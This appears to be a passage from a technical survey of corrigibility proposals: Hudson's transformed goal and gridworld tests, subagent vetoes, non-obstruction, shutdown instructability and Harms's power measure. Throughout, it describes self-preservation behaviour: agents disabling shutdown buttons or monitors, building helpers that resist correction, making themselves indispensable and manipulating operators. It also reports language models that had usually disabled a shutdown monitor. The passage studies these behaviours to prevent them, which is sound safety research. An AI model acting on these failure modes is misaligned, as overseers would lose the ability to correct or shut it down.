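Like the causal version of indifference, the scheme gives the agent no reason to manipulate what a button press indicates about the outcome. If the agent gambles and arranges for its button to be pressed when it loses, the gamble is scored as if the agent refused the press, so the loss still counts.

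### What the theorem proves

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same in a world where updates had no effect. Let P be the real transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. For any set of states C, let P_C be the same probabilities with one change: when the agent is in C and an update through a designated channel would have changed its goal, the rest of the world turns out the same but the goal stays as it was. The goal is corrigible if

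best actions under P = best actions under P_C

in every state and for every choice of C. The original goal in the button example fails this test if the agent cannot refuse, because its best action is to disable the button under P and to work under P_C.

The main theorem is that the transformed goal is corrigible whenever the original goal is "basic", meaning that its rewards do not depend on which goal the agent has. A goal that values its own survival for its own sake is not basic. The proof relies on the fact that a refused update changes nothing, so P and P_C give the same probabilities once the agent has refused. The transformed reward depends only on what happens after refusing, and the agent ignores later rewards, so its best actions are the same under both.

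The second half of the theorem shows that, up to the first update signal, an agent with the transformed goal can earn as much under G as one that pursues G directly. This requires that the world respond to the agent's actions and not to its goal, except that its present goal may have some extra chance of persisting. People break this condition if they treat a corrigible agent differently. Hudson expects this to help the corrigible agent, since people will be more willing to cooperate with it. It could also hurt the agent if a rival with access to a designated channel keeps interrupting it.

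The revised paper, which Hudson presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, adds that no other corrigible goal leads to better performance under G while the goal persists. It also proves that the agent has no reason to stop anyone from overriding an action halfway through. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an interruption doesn't reduce its reward, as it would if the agent were rewarded for actual results. If the agent has enough actions to choose from, only goals that do not reward actual results can leave it with no reason to prevent these overrides.

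### Helpers and goal tampering

An agent that accepts updates might still build a helper that does not. To prevent this, Hudson extends the right of refusal to every agent the first one builds, and to every agent those agents build. A helper that accepts correction then has the same value in the calculation as one that resists it, because the first agent could refuse updates on the helper's behalf.

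A resistant helper might still be easier to build. The designer therefore lists the actions that create one and subtracts from their value a penalty larger than the gap between the highest and lowest values of Q. Applying the transformation to this penalized goal produces an agent that never takes a listed action.

The theorem for this extension also guarantees equal performance, but only relative to an agent that already has the penalty. If the best plan under G was to build a helper that takes few resources to build and ignores the button, the agent has to give up that plan, and the comparison doesn't count the loss.

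The list is a harder problem. Hudson does not attempt a general definition of creating an agent, but suggests that for now the list could cover training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would not cover Armstrong's robot assembling a helper from spare parts and giving it a simple rule to follow, or Holtman's factory agent building an assembly line whose controller cannot process a stop signal.

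Hudson has also defended leaving such matters out of corrigibility. In a discussion under an earlier forum post, *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson classed the manipulation of programmers as a problem of safe exploration, because its effects would be drastic and permanent. An agent that is indifferent to changes in its goal can also have a preference against manipulation without conflict, but someone has to supply that preference. The transformation removes the agent's motive to manipulate people to avoid an update, but if the original goal rewards approval from users, the agent still has a reason to manipulate them to get it.

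Goal tampering, the opposite of resisting an update, is when the agent changes its own goal to one that is easier to satisfy. Hudson tests for it by capping the value of each outcome at what it would be if the agent had kept its goal. If the cap changes which actions are best, some action was attractive only because it led to an easier goal. The transformed goal passes this test because the agent receives its reward before the action can change anything. It passes even if training has gone slightly wrong and the agent values the reward signal itself.

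The remaining part of the system is the critic, which predicts Q. A critic trained for accuracy might favour actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson proposes using two competing critics, which preserves the incentive for accuracy but leaves them neutral about which action the agent takes.

### The gridworld experiments

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32. Each tile had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down unless it first pushed a button to disable that tile. Only one tile was a designated channel, whose signal the agent could refuse. Refusal had no effect on the other tile. The agent was meant to disable that other tile and leave the designated one working.

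Hudson compared five agents, each trained with 64 random seeds. A standard agent learned from the task reward alone. Two others also received a reward for shutting down on request through the designated channel, set at 2 for one agent and 128 for the other. A fourth could not refuse shutdown, and the fifth had the transformed goal with δ = 8. Training began with 512 episodes of demonstrations that mostly refused shutdown, followed by 1,024 episodes in which the agents learned from their own actions.

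| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the designated tile | Reached the goal when that tile was already off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 11% | 98% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 6% | 11% | 97% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9% | 11% | 98% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 63% | 63% |
| Transformed goal | 89% | 3% | 100% |

The first two columns come from tests in which both tiles worked. Because the designated tile sent a signal only 90% of the time, the agent with the transformed goal accepted nearly every signal. The agent that could not refuse usually disabled the tile instead, as the off-switch game predicts.

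The comparison with the large reward is less informative. An agent that prefers a reward of 128 to one of 32 should accept shutdown, and should even step back onto the tile until a signal comes. The trained agent did neither, probably because demonstrations had taught it to refuse and it then explored too little to discover the larger reward. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about the incentive that such a reward creates.

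The second experiment tested a change of goal. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it had a 90% chance of triggering an update. If the agent accepted the update, a policy that picked only ripe fruit took over. The intended behaviour was to pick fruit whether or not it was supervised and to accept any update.

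Hudson trained the same five types of agent with 32 random seeds, this time with δ = 2 and rewards of 1 and 64 for accepting updates. Each agent was then tested in 1,024 new environments, for 32 steps each, at three densities of fruit.

| Agent | Accepted, fruit on 60% of tiles | Accepted, fruit on 40% | Accepted, fruit on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Small reward for updates | 5% | 5% | 5% |
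| Unable to refuse | 30% | 48% | 65% |
| Large reward for updates | 96% | 88% | 74% |
| Transformed goal | 98% | 98% | 95% |

At the highest density, the agent that could not refuse picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with 7.82 for the standard agent. It also picked fewer ripe ones, 5.44 versus 8.09, so avoiding supervision reduced its task reward.

When fruit was plentiful, the large reward did about as well as the transformation. But when an agent stood next to a ripe fruit and nothing else, the agent with the large reward often left it to look for a supervised fruit, while the agent with the transformed goal behaved much more like one trained without any updates. This is better evidence for the scheme than the first experiment, because here the agent with the large reward learned the behaviour its reward favoured, and that behaviour was undesirable.

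Neither experiment let the agent build a helper or gave a refusal any consequences beyond the update itself. In the 2026 version, Hudson also described a transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. With this prompt, models that had usually disabled a monitor that could shut them down almost never did so, and they kept pursuing the task. However, the prompt told them not to disable the monitor, so the result may show only that they follow instructions. Hudson did not train them on transformed rewards. No independent group appears to have tested the scheme yet.

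### When refusal might fail

The agent leaves the button alone because refusing would keep it running just as well as disabling the button would. Suppose instead that refusing keeps the agent running only with probability r. In the button example, working and refusing is then worth 7 + 5r, while disabling the button is still worth 10, so the agent works only if r exceeds 0.6.

This is the same threshold that λ had to pass when the penalty compared each action with doing nothing, and it rises towards 1 as the second reward grows. An agent with much to gain from staying on therefore needs to be almost certain that people will honour a refusal.

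Refusal can fail, for example if the channel carries out the update anyway. The proof then no longer applies, because it assumes that a refused update changes nothing.

Alternatively, the refusal might succeed, and the alarmed principal might then cut the power. The proof still holds, since cutting the power is not a designated channel. But the agent has a reason to disable the button quietly if that would avoid the confrontation, and its goal still meets the formal definition of corrigible. Taylor found a similar problem with utility indifference, where the agent prepared for the bombs that engineers might use if the button stuck.

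Hudson has suggested also conditioning Q on the refusal succeeding. If success is nearly certain, this changes little in most cases, but it could matter a great deal if people override refusals mainly when something has gone badly wrong. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000, and people override the refusal exactly when the catastrophe occurs. Q then leaves out the catastrophe and its expected loss of 10, which is managing the news again on a smaller scale.

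A trained critic also needs examples of refusals that worked. If its training data contains none, its estimate of Q(s, a₀) is a guess, and if the data shows people ignoring refusals, it will learn that refusing is useless. Hudson proposes letting some updates fail at random during training, less often as training goes on. If each attempt fails independently, a principal can get an important update through by sending it repeatedly. But the developer still has to tolerate some failed corrections in a system whose goal is not yet finished.

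A reader of the proposal objected that the critic must first learn what happens in a world without corrections, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that pretraining would already provide much of the required knowledge, and that training any advanced system outside a simulation raises the same difficulty.

### Other ways to block an update

The agent must also lose less value by refusing than by any alternative. Hudson notes that the scheme does not strictly discourage blocking updates if the agent loses nothing by doing so. In the off-switch game with c = 0, unplugging the switch and leaving it alone both have value U* + δ. The critic must also estimate the two values accurately enough to detect a difference of c.

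An agent with the transformed goal will sell the button for a high enough price, just as an indifferent agent would. Raising δ does not help, because the agent receives δ whether or not it sells. Selling would also be the best action if presses had no effect, so the goal still counts as corrigible under the definition, which only rules out disabling the button to avoid an update. Nayebi's objective would penalize the sale because it ranks keeping the switch accessible above the task.

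The agent keeps its full incentive to resist updates through undesignated channels. This was intended in the first gridworld, and it could protect an agent from strangers. But it also gives the agent a reason to block any channel the principal thinks of after the agent is running. Hudson recommends designating many channels, such as several buttons, spoken code phrases, time limits and a switch that triggers if someone disrupts the others.

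### Plans that rely on never being stopped

The agent chooses the actions that would be best if it refused every update, but it accepts updates when they come. This can be dangerous because some plans are safe only if the agent keeps running.

We can see this by adding a fourth action to the button example. In the first step, the agent can start a chemical reaction that earns 4. Someone has to tend the reaction in the second step, or it explodes, which is worth −100 under the agent's own goal. An agent that refuses the press will be there to tend it, so starting the reaction is worth 14, compared with 12 for working.

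The agent with the transformed goal therefore starts the reaction and accepts the button press. Half the time, the principal presses the button, the agent shuts down as it should, and the reaction explodes. The expected value under the original goal is 4 + 5 − 50, or −41, whereas working would have given 7. The theorem on performance does not rule this out because it covers only value up to the first update signal.

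Hudson acknowledges that the transformation ensures only that the agent shuts down when asked. *Human Control* also requires that shutdown itself do no harm and that people know enough to ask for it when it would help. Hudson would meet these requirements through the original goal, which the designer then transforms. This is difficult because the original goal in this example already counts the explosion as a disaster, and the agent still ignores the explosion because it never happens in the world used for scoring.

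The designer would instead have to penalize starting a reaction that needs tending, by more than 2 in this case. Hudson suggests combining the scheme with methods that encourage cautious actions, including AUP. An inaction rollout would predict the explosion, because it assumes the agent does nothing after starting the reaction. But the designer would then also have to deal with the difficulties of choosing a null action.

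Caution also matters because this agent, like an indifferent one, fully pursues a flawed goal until someone corrects it, and may do serious damage before then.

### Decision theory and trained models

Hudson first described the transformation in a forum post that later became the paper. The proofs assume that the agent follows causal decision theory, judging an action by what it brings about. A reader doubted that real systems would fit this assumption. Current language models can reason in other ways, such as by considering what a choice is evidence of. The reader also argued that reinforcement learning improves a whole policy instead of single choices, and so resembles functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs.

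This matters because the scheme relies on the agent ignoring every reward except the next one. That reward is a prediction that depends on how the agent is expected to behave later. An agent that chose its policy as a whole could gain by considering how its behaviour at one step affects the predictions that determine its rewards at other steps.

Hudson agreed that a language model can follow another decision theory, but expected training to select against this. If training did not, developers could train the model on examples of causal reasoning or write causal decision theory into the principles they train it to follow. Hudson worried that neither would be robust.

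The reader also objected that trained models do not pursue reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, and the resulting model need not want the reward or anything else. Hudson agreed that this describes present models, but replied that such models also have less reason to resist updates, since the incentive to resist comes from a goal to protect. Future models may become more goal-directed because that improves performance.

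In either case, Hudson argues, the transformed rewards push training in the right direction, because accepting an update always earns more than refusing it, and giving something up to avoid an update never earns extra. This argument about what training would encourage is reasonable, and the gridworld results fit it, but it is weaker than the theorem, which describes an agent that has fully learned the transformed goal and always chooses the best action.

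## The default action when two subagents disagree

Utility indifference and Hudson's corrigibility transformation both adjust the objective of a single decision-maker. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) instead puts two decision-makers, called subagents, inside one agent and lets each veto the other's plans. We use "successors" for machines that the agent builds, which are not subagents in this sense.

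An earlier post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, explains why one decision-maker may not be enough. The agent should be unwilling to trade shutdown for running, or running for shutdown. An expected utility maximiser cannot have this gap in its preferences, because even if it is indifferent between the two, a small bonus for either one will sway it. Two subagents with vetoes can have the gap, because each blocks any trade that harms it.

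### How the veto works

The agent acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. Its two subagents have different utility functions, u₁ for the normal task and u₂ for shutting down:

Subagent 1 maximises E[u₁ | do(not pressed), observations]

Subagent 2 maximises E[u₂ | do(pressed), observations]

The interventions, written do(…), work as in causal indifference. Subagent 1 therefore plans as if the button will stay up whatever happens, and subagent 2 plans as if it will go down. If either vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action chosen by the designer. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents reason ideally, can make binding contracts and cannot seize control of the agent. They also assume that the default is not the best outcome for either subagent.

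The first of their three claims about this design is that the subagents bet all their influence on the button. Subagent 1 is sure that nobody will press it, so it expects to lose nothing by promising subagent 2 full control if somebody does. Subagent 2 is equally sure that somebody will press it, so it gives up control if nobody does. Once the agent sees whether the button was pressed, one subagent takes over completely.

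The second claim is that the agent keeps both options open, because its first action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents. Subagent 2 would normally veto a successor that maximises only u₁, since that successor would keep running after the button is pressed. In Wentworth's example of the two car-making machines, this rules out the petrol-only machine, provided that a machine left running counts as a failed shutdown under u₂.

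The third claim is that the agent leaves the button alone, since neither subagent believes it can influence whether the button is pressed. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident of this claim, and worry that the agent might acquire a reason to influence the button through bets with outsiders who predict the press more accurately. Someone in the comments suggested adding a third subagent that has accurate beliefs and only tries to make money on the agent's internal bets, but it was unclear whether this subagent would itself create a reason to influence the button.

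The third claim depends on the interventions. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024) leaves them out and finds that the claim fails. Nash bargaining chooses the option with the highest product of the two utilities. Suppose u₂ is 1 if the agent shuts down after a press, 0 if it fails to, and c if nobody presses the button. In the two-step button example, working earns 2 and an agent still running afterwards earns another 10. The product for working is 2 if someone presses the button and 12c if nobody does. The agent therefore gains by preventing the press if c is above 1/6, and by causing one if c is below 1/6. Wentworth replied that the interventions were the main missing piece.

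Even with the interventions, neither subagent protects the button for the principal. Wentworth confirmed in the comments that subagent 2 would not veto removing the button, because it expects the press to happen anyway. Both subagents want the agent to read the button accurately, since each expects the reading to be in its favour. But a commenter pointed out that they might therefore lock the button in a vault full of sensors, where nobody could cover it up or press it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agent also doesn't particularly care if its work kills the people who operate the button.

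### The default as a bargaining floor

If E₁ and E₂ are the utilities that the two subagents expect, the agent can take an action a only if

E₁(a) ≥ E₁(default)

E₂(a) ≥ E₂(default)

The default therefore affects the agent's behaviour even if neither subagent ever uses its veto. Wentworth and Lorell list the choice of default first among the new problems their design creates. The obvious default is to do nothing, but this works only if u₂ ranks something above idleness. If subagent 2 values an idle agent as highly as one that has been shut down, it gains nothing from any agreement and can veto everything. The bet on the button also fails, because subagent 2 has no use for the control it would receive after a press.

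For example, suppose subagent 2 assigns a value of 1 to a clean shutdown, in which the agent saves its records and switches off its machinery. It assigns d to standing idle and 0 to a failed shutdown. Working in the first step has probability p of starting something that a shutdown won't stop. If the subagents agree that the agent will work and then shut down cleanly after a press, subagent 2 expects 1 − p. If the talks fail, it gets d, so it accepts the agreement only if p is at most 1 − d.

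| Value of standing idle to subagent 2 | Highest risk of a failed shutdown it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | None, and it gains nothing by agreeing |
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% |

The designer has to make idleness worse than a clean shutdown so that subagent 2 will let the agent work, but the worse idleness is, the more risk subagent 2 accepts. The order of the negotiations also matters. Neither subagent seems to lose anything by betting on the button, so they could settle the bet before discussing the first action. Subagent 2 would then expect a clean shutdown even if the agent stayed idle in the first step. This would raise the floor to 1, so subagent 2 would veto work that carried any risk.

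A commenter suggested keeping "do nothing" as the default and adding an action that does nothing except give subagent 2 a reward of 1. This gives subagent 2 something to bargain for without the designer having to describe a better kind of shutdown. But the size of the reward again determines how much risk subagent 2 accepts. If plain idling is worth 1 and rewarded idling is worth 2, it will accept a 50% chance of a failed shutdown worth 0. With a reward of 0.01, it will accept only about a 1% chance. Subagent 2 would also prefer to collect the reward in the first step, when the agent is supposed to be working.

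### When a veto becomes a threat

If the default action is harmful, as doing nothing would be in a moving car, the subagent it harms less can use its veto as a threat.

The default action affects the outcome of Nash bargaining, which in its general form maximizes the product of each side's gain over what it would get if they failed to agree. Suppose the agent divides a day between production, which subagent 1 wants, and making itself easier to shut down, which subagent 2 wants. Each subagent's utility is the share of the day spent on its own activity. If x is the share spent on production and the default is worth 0 to both, the product is x(1 − x), which is largest when they split the day equally.

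If the default wrecks the factory, it might be worth −1 to subagent 1 and still 0 to subagent 2. The product is then (x + 1)(1 − x), highest when x is 0, so subagent 2 gets the whole day. If the default instead damages the off switch and is worth −1 to subagent 2, subagent 1 gets the whole day and the agent does nothing to make shutdown easier.

Wentworth and Lorell would give subagent 1 most of the bargaining power, so that people can see how the agent behaves when it mostly pursues its task. A.H. describes a version of Nash bargaining that does this by raising each side's utility to a power before multiplying. With powers of 0.9 for subagent 1 and 0.1 for subagent 2, production gets 90% of the day if the default is worth 0 to both, but only 80% if the default wrecks the factory. To get the intended division, the designer therefore has to know how bad the default is for each subagent.

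The weights also assume that the subagents bargain in good faith. A commenter objected that either subagent could demand an equal share and commit to vetoing everything until it got one. Proposed remedies included making some vetoes less likely to succeed and giving the subagents different beliefs about how the other would respond, but the commenter who listed them doubted they would work.

Another commenter thought that choosing the default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem. That is too pessimistic for a machine with a known safe stop, such as a robot that can lower its arm and wait. The claim is more accurate for an agent whose inaction can do damage, because the designer must find a default that is safe to carry out and gives both subagents suitable bargaining positions.

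### More chances to press the button

Two subagents are enough if people have only one chance to press the button. If people have more chances, the subagents might agree to build a successor that pursues u₂ if someone presses the button in the first round and otherwise pursues u₁ forever. Subagent 2 has no objection because it is sure that someone will press the button in the first round, but the button does nothing after that round.

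Wentworth and Lorell therefore propose one subagent for each time the first press could come, and another for the case where it never comes. If the first press could come on any of 365 days, the agent would have 366 subagents, and each of its actions would have to be at least as good as the default for all of them.

They hope to extend the design to instructions other than shutdown, with a subagent for each sequence of instructions that people might give. A commenter warned that with so many vetoes, some subagent would almost always object. If 1,000 subagents each had an independent 1% chance of vetoing an action, they would all allow only about one action in 23,000. Another participant replied that subagents for neighbouring press times would want nearly the same things, so their vetoes would not be independent. This reply is reasonable for a shutdown button but helps less with unrelated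 instructions, such as building a power plant and baking a cake.

### Thornley's investment example

In a comment on the proposal, Thornley argued that the vetoes might prevent any long-term investment. If nobody shuts the agent down, its two options achieve its goals to the following extent at each step:

| Action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Each later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
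| Invest | −1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The subagent for a press at step two is certain that shutdown will come before the investment pays off. It compares −1 from investing with 0 from not investing, and vetoes the investment. It would do so whatever the real probability of an early shutdown. If that probability were 1% and the agent would otherwise run for ten steps, investing would be worth 88.1 on average, since it loses 1 and has a 99% chance of earning 90.

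Wentworth replied that the result depends on how the shutdown utility function treats these numbers. The numbers measure success at the normal task, so an action that lowers subagent 1's utility by one unit may have a completely unrelated value for a subagent that wants shutdown.

This answers the example as Thornley stated it, but it limits how the designer can define u₂. A designer might want u₂ to include the work done before shutdown, so that the agent stays useful until someone stops it. In that case, the veto returns. Even if u₂ ignores that work, the subagent may object to the investment for another reason, such as new machinery that takes longer to switch off. The suggested reward of 1 for an idle step could help here. If the subagent can collect it after a press only by agreeing to the investment, the reward exactly offsets the loss of 1, but it would not offset a loss of 2.

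Thornley also objected that every subagent has to be badly mistaken about the chance of shutdown. Such a mistake might be hard to maintain and might distort the subagents' other beliefs. Wentworth agreed that this was a drawback.

### A single agent with the same floor

Wentworth and Lorell assume that neither subagent can break out and act alone. A commenter thought this assumption hid a serious problem, because each subagent would have a reason to destroy the other before the button is pressed, which would remove the other's veto.

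Another reader proposed dropping the subagents. A single agent would estimate each action's expected value under both utility functions and consider only actions that beat the default under both. This removes the negotiations and threats, and leaves no rival subagent to destroy. The design would still need the interventions on the button and a rule for choosing among the permitted actions.

That rule matters because an agent that simply maximised u₁ among the permitted actions would use up nearly all the slack in the other condition. Suppose the default is worth 0 under u₁ and 0.9 under u₂, and a clean shutdown is again worth 1. Careful work is worth 11 under u₁ and carries no risk of a failed shutdown, while fast work is worth 12 and carries a 9% risk. Under u₂, careful work is worth 1 and fast work 0.91, so both beat the default under both functions, and the agent chooses fast work. Nash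 bargaining between two subagents would choose careful work, because it maximises the product of their gains over the default, which is 11 × 0.1 = 1.1 for careful work and 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 for fast work. If the default were worth 0.5 under u₂, the single agent could choose work with a risk of almost 50%.

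## Comparing people's power with and without the agent

Rohin Shah doubted that limiting an agent's power would protect people's ability to get what they want. Some researchers therefore measure that ability directly. They usually compare it with what it would be if the agent were off, shut down or idle.

### Non-obstruction

In 2020, Alexander Turner proposed a criterion called non-obstruction. For every goal people might have, switching the AI on should leave them no worse off than leaving it off. If G is a set of goals, the criterion is

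V_g(on) ≥ V_g(off) for every goal g in G

V_g is the value people can expect, judged by goal g, if they follow their best plan for g and the AI follows its actual policy.

In Turner's example, people can choose between doughnuts and dogs without the AI, and the AI can also produce pancakes. Suppose each goal assigns 1 to its favourite outcome and 0 to the others.

| | People who want doughnuts | People who want dogs | People who want pancakes |
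|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AI that always makes pancakes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI that provides what people ask for | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because the AI has to follow one policy whatever people's goal turns out to be, it can satisfy the criterion for many goals only if the outcome still depends on what people do. Turner regards this as the main reason to want corrigibility. If people can correct an AI without being manipulated by it, turning it on will rarely leave them much worse off, unless it acts too fast for them to respond.

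An AI can be non-obstructive without being corrigible. It could hide, pay for the small amount of energy it uses and destroy itself once people have built something better. It could also make people far more capable while giving them no way to switch it off. Turner accepts both cases, but adds that designers would still want to be able to correct the AI, because it is hard to know in advance whether it will empower people.

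A larger G makes the criterion harder to satisfy. An AI that prevents torture obstructs anyone who wants to torture, and every AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI. The designer has to leave such goals out, which requires judging which goals are worth protecting. If G is too small, the criterion protects very little. For example, if G contained only people's initial values, a dictator that perfectly served those values would satisfy the criterion while obstructing most other goals.

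The criterion also depends on what would happen if the AI were off. If some other AI would soon kill everyone, an AI that kills everyone passes. If people would switch on a similar AI instead, the comparison has the same problem as comparing against a world in which the AI never started. Turner instead imagines what people could reasonably achieve by their own efforts within, say, a month. This is easier to reason about, but it may differ from what would actually happen with the AI off.

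One reader objected that even a realistic off world can be a bad standard. Without this AI, people might build a different powerful system and mistakenly aim it at a narrow goal, such as a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. The off value of that goal would then be very high. If the goal is in G, a non-obstructive AI has to match that value, even if people would later regret it and even if sacrificing a little of that value would greatly benefit every other goal.

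The same rule can prevent an AI from giving good advice. Suppose people are unsure which of two goals they have, and their current plan is ideal for the first. The AI knows of another plan that is 99% as good for the first goal and two and a half times as good for the second. Under the rule, the AI can't tell people about this plan if doing so would make them switch to it.

Turner suggested a margin, so that people need only keep, for example, 98% of the off value for each goal. The AI could then recommend the second plan. The reader agreed that this would handle the likely cases, but had no method for calculating the size of the margin. Turner also replied that non-obstruction is meant to explain why people want corrigibility, not to serve as a rule for selecting policies. This is a fair defence of the concept, but a designer still needs some other rule to build into the agent.

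The comparison also depends on how well people plan. If the calculation assumes that they always pursue their goals competently, an AI can satisfy the criterion by creating a situation in which competent people do better but anyone who makes a mistake suffers a disaster. The criterion protects real people only if the calculation includes their mistakes.

### Shutdown as the reference outcome

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt replace the world in which the AI was never switched on with one in which it shuts down. In their model, the agent acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent acts again. U is the person's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

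- Obedience: if a request for shutdown arrives for any reason, the agent shuts down, along with any other agents it has built. As a formula, P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the person always requests shutdown when, given what they can see, they should expect shutdown to be better than letting the agent continue. The agent has to behave in a way that keeps the person vigilant.
- Caution: if the agent were shut down in every case, the person's expected utility would be at least neutral. As a formula, E[U | do(shutdown)] ≥ 0.

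Together these conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least 0. When shutdown is better than continuing, a vigilant person requests it and an obedient agent complies, so the person gets the value of shutdown. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The agent therefore does at least as well on average as one that always shuts down, and caution ensures that always shutting down gives an expected utility of at least 0.

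Vigilance involves comparing letting the agent continue with shutting it down now, after it has already changed the world. Caution involves comparing the result of shutdown with a fixed neutral level. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable. Suppose it reorganises a hospital so that keeping the agent running has a value of −10 and shutting it down has a value of −50. A vigilant person will let it run, so an obedient agent never gets a request to stop.

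If the person assigns the explosion the same value it has under the agent's goal, caution would also rule out the chemical reaction that defeated Hudson's scheme, because shutdown during the reaction would be worth −96.

*Human Control* uses this model to test Michael Dennis's conjecture, made in a comment to Turner, that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. The paper proves that an agent is obedient and keeps people vigilant if and only if it remains non-obstructive under every change in people's values and behaviour that preserves their vigilance. If the agent might disobey or let vigilance lapse, even rarely, people could have values that make the failure arbitrarily harmful.

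The paper illustrates this with a chatbot that manipulates its user into requesting the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they request. It shuts down exactly when it should, so it serves the user's current values. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's value is −1, while shutting down would be worth 0. An agent that obeys without manipulating the user doesn't have this problem.

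The theorem uses a weaker version of non-obstruction than Turner's, because it compares running the agent with shutting it down, not with never having switched it on. The hospital agent passes the weaker test because the outcome with it running (−10) is better than the outcome if it is shut down (−50). The agent fails Turner's test if the hospital would have been at the neutral level without it. The stepwise and initial inaction baselines differ in a similar way. Once the agent has made shutdown harmful, a comparison with shutdown includes that harm in the baseline.

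All three conditions together still permit some manipulation. *Human Control* gives the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the manipulation, a vigilant person has no reason to stop the agent. The agent could even manipulate people into being vigilant.

The paper also gives an algorithm that maximises any chosen reward subject to the three conditions. It works whenever some policy meets them, but vigilance and caution are defined by the person's true utility, and a designer who could calculate that utility could have the agent maximise it directly. In practice, they would have to approximate the conditions, for example by having other AI systems debate a plan to help people stay vigilant, or by using AUP to keep effects small. Neither method comes close to guaranteeing vigilance with probability one, which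 the theorem requires.

The designer also has to define shutdown. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be disastrous, and switching off one that has delegated its work to other machines might accomplish nothing. Ideally, the system would stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly, but that is a much more complicated reference outcome than a machine that is off.

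### Harms's measure of power

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, tried to write corrigibility as a single quantity that an agent could maximise. The agent should increase people's power without changing their values, where both are compared with what they would be under the null policy π₀, in which the agent does nothing.

Harms considers a person powerful if the world responds to what they do. Let v be the person's values, which assign a number to each outcome, and let v′ be another set of values drawn at random. Power is the difference between two averages of v(outcome):

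power = average when v determines the action − average when v′ determines the action

In both averages, the person's values are v′ as far as the rest of the world can tell. The averages differ only in whether the action reflects v or v′. An outcome that good servants would have produced without instruction therefore doesn't count as power.

Harms illustrates this with Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her first servants bring what she orders 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza 64.5% of the time and cake and broccoli 17.75% each, so the average value of her meals is 44.5. If random values determined her orders, each food would be equally likely and the average would be 13.3.

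| Servants | Average when Alice's values determine the order | Average when random values do | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the order 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring the order | 70.0 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Ignore the order and read her preferences from her body language | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

The last servants would always bring the real Alice her pizza, but she has no power over her meals because her orders make no difference. This result fits the idea of corrigibility well, since an agent that does what people want without listening to them will also ignore them when it misjudges what they want.

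The random values come from a fixed distribution that favours simple values. If Harms had used the agent's prediction of people's values instead, the agent could increase the measured power just by making those values less predictable.

The complete measure averages power over possible values and situations, then compares the agent's policy π with the null policy:

corrigibility(π) = [power(π) − power(π₀)] × similarity(π, π₀)

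The similarity is 1 if people's values would have the same probabilities under both policies, and approaches 0 as the probabilities diverge. Harms suggests e^(−D) as one candidate, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. An agent that does nothing always scores 0.

The multiplication means the designer doesn't have to decide how many units of power a change in values is worth. But an agent that changes values can still outscore one that doesn't. An agent that raises power by 25 and leaves values alone scores 25, while one that raises power by 60 and halves the similarity scores 30.

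### What people would do with an idle AI

The null policy causes trouble because people would probably deactivate an agent that did nothing and build another. Over time, the replacement would influence their values, and the similarity term would reward the real agent for influencing them in the same way.

Suppose 20% of people now hold some view, and a replacement AI would eventually raise that share to 80%. If the real agent leaves people alone, the similarity is e^(−0.83), or 0.44, so it loses more than half its score. If it also raises the share to 80%, the similarity is 1, so a term meant to prevent brainwashing gives the agent an incentive to do it.

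The term also penalizes an agent for helping people reflect. Harms gives the example of talking about the history of philosophy, which might change people's values in ways they would welcome. This conversation doesn't happen under the null policy, so any change in values it causes lowers the similarity.

In a discussion of the measure, a reader pointed out that the agent also couldn't protect people from manipulation by others. If an outsider would shift people's values if the agent did nothing, preventing the shift would count as a change. Harms agreed and added that the agent couldn't even give people a fortress to protect themselves. In the extreme case, it might manipulate people on behalf of outsiders who would otherwise have done so themselves. This is the same interference problem as in the example of the vase on a conveyor belt, applied to people's values.

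The reader had hoped that corrigibility would let designers avoid having to understand human values, but doubted it would if the agent had to recognise improper influence on those values. Harms replied that designers wouldn't need to specify human values in advance, but admitted that the machine would have to learn roughly what those values are to avoid disturbing them.

### Inaction for the present moment only

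To repair the comparison, Harms proposes imagining that the agent does nothing only at the present moment. Suppose a random device has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of freezing the agent for a minute, and the agent otherwise acts normally. The reference is what people's values would be if the agent froze this minute. People would have no time to build a replacement, and a fortress the agent had already built at their request would still protect them.

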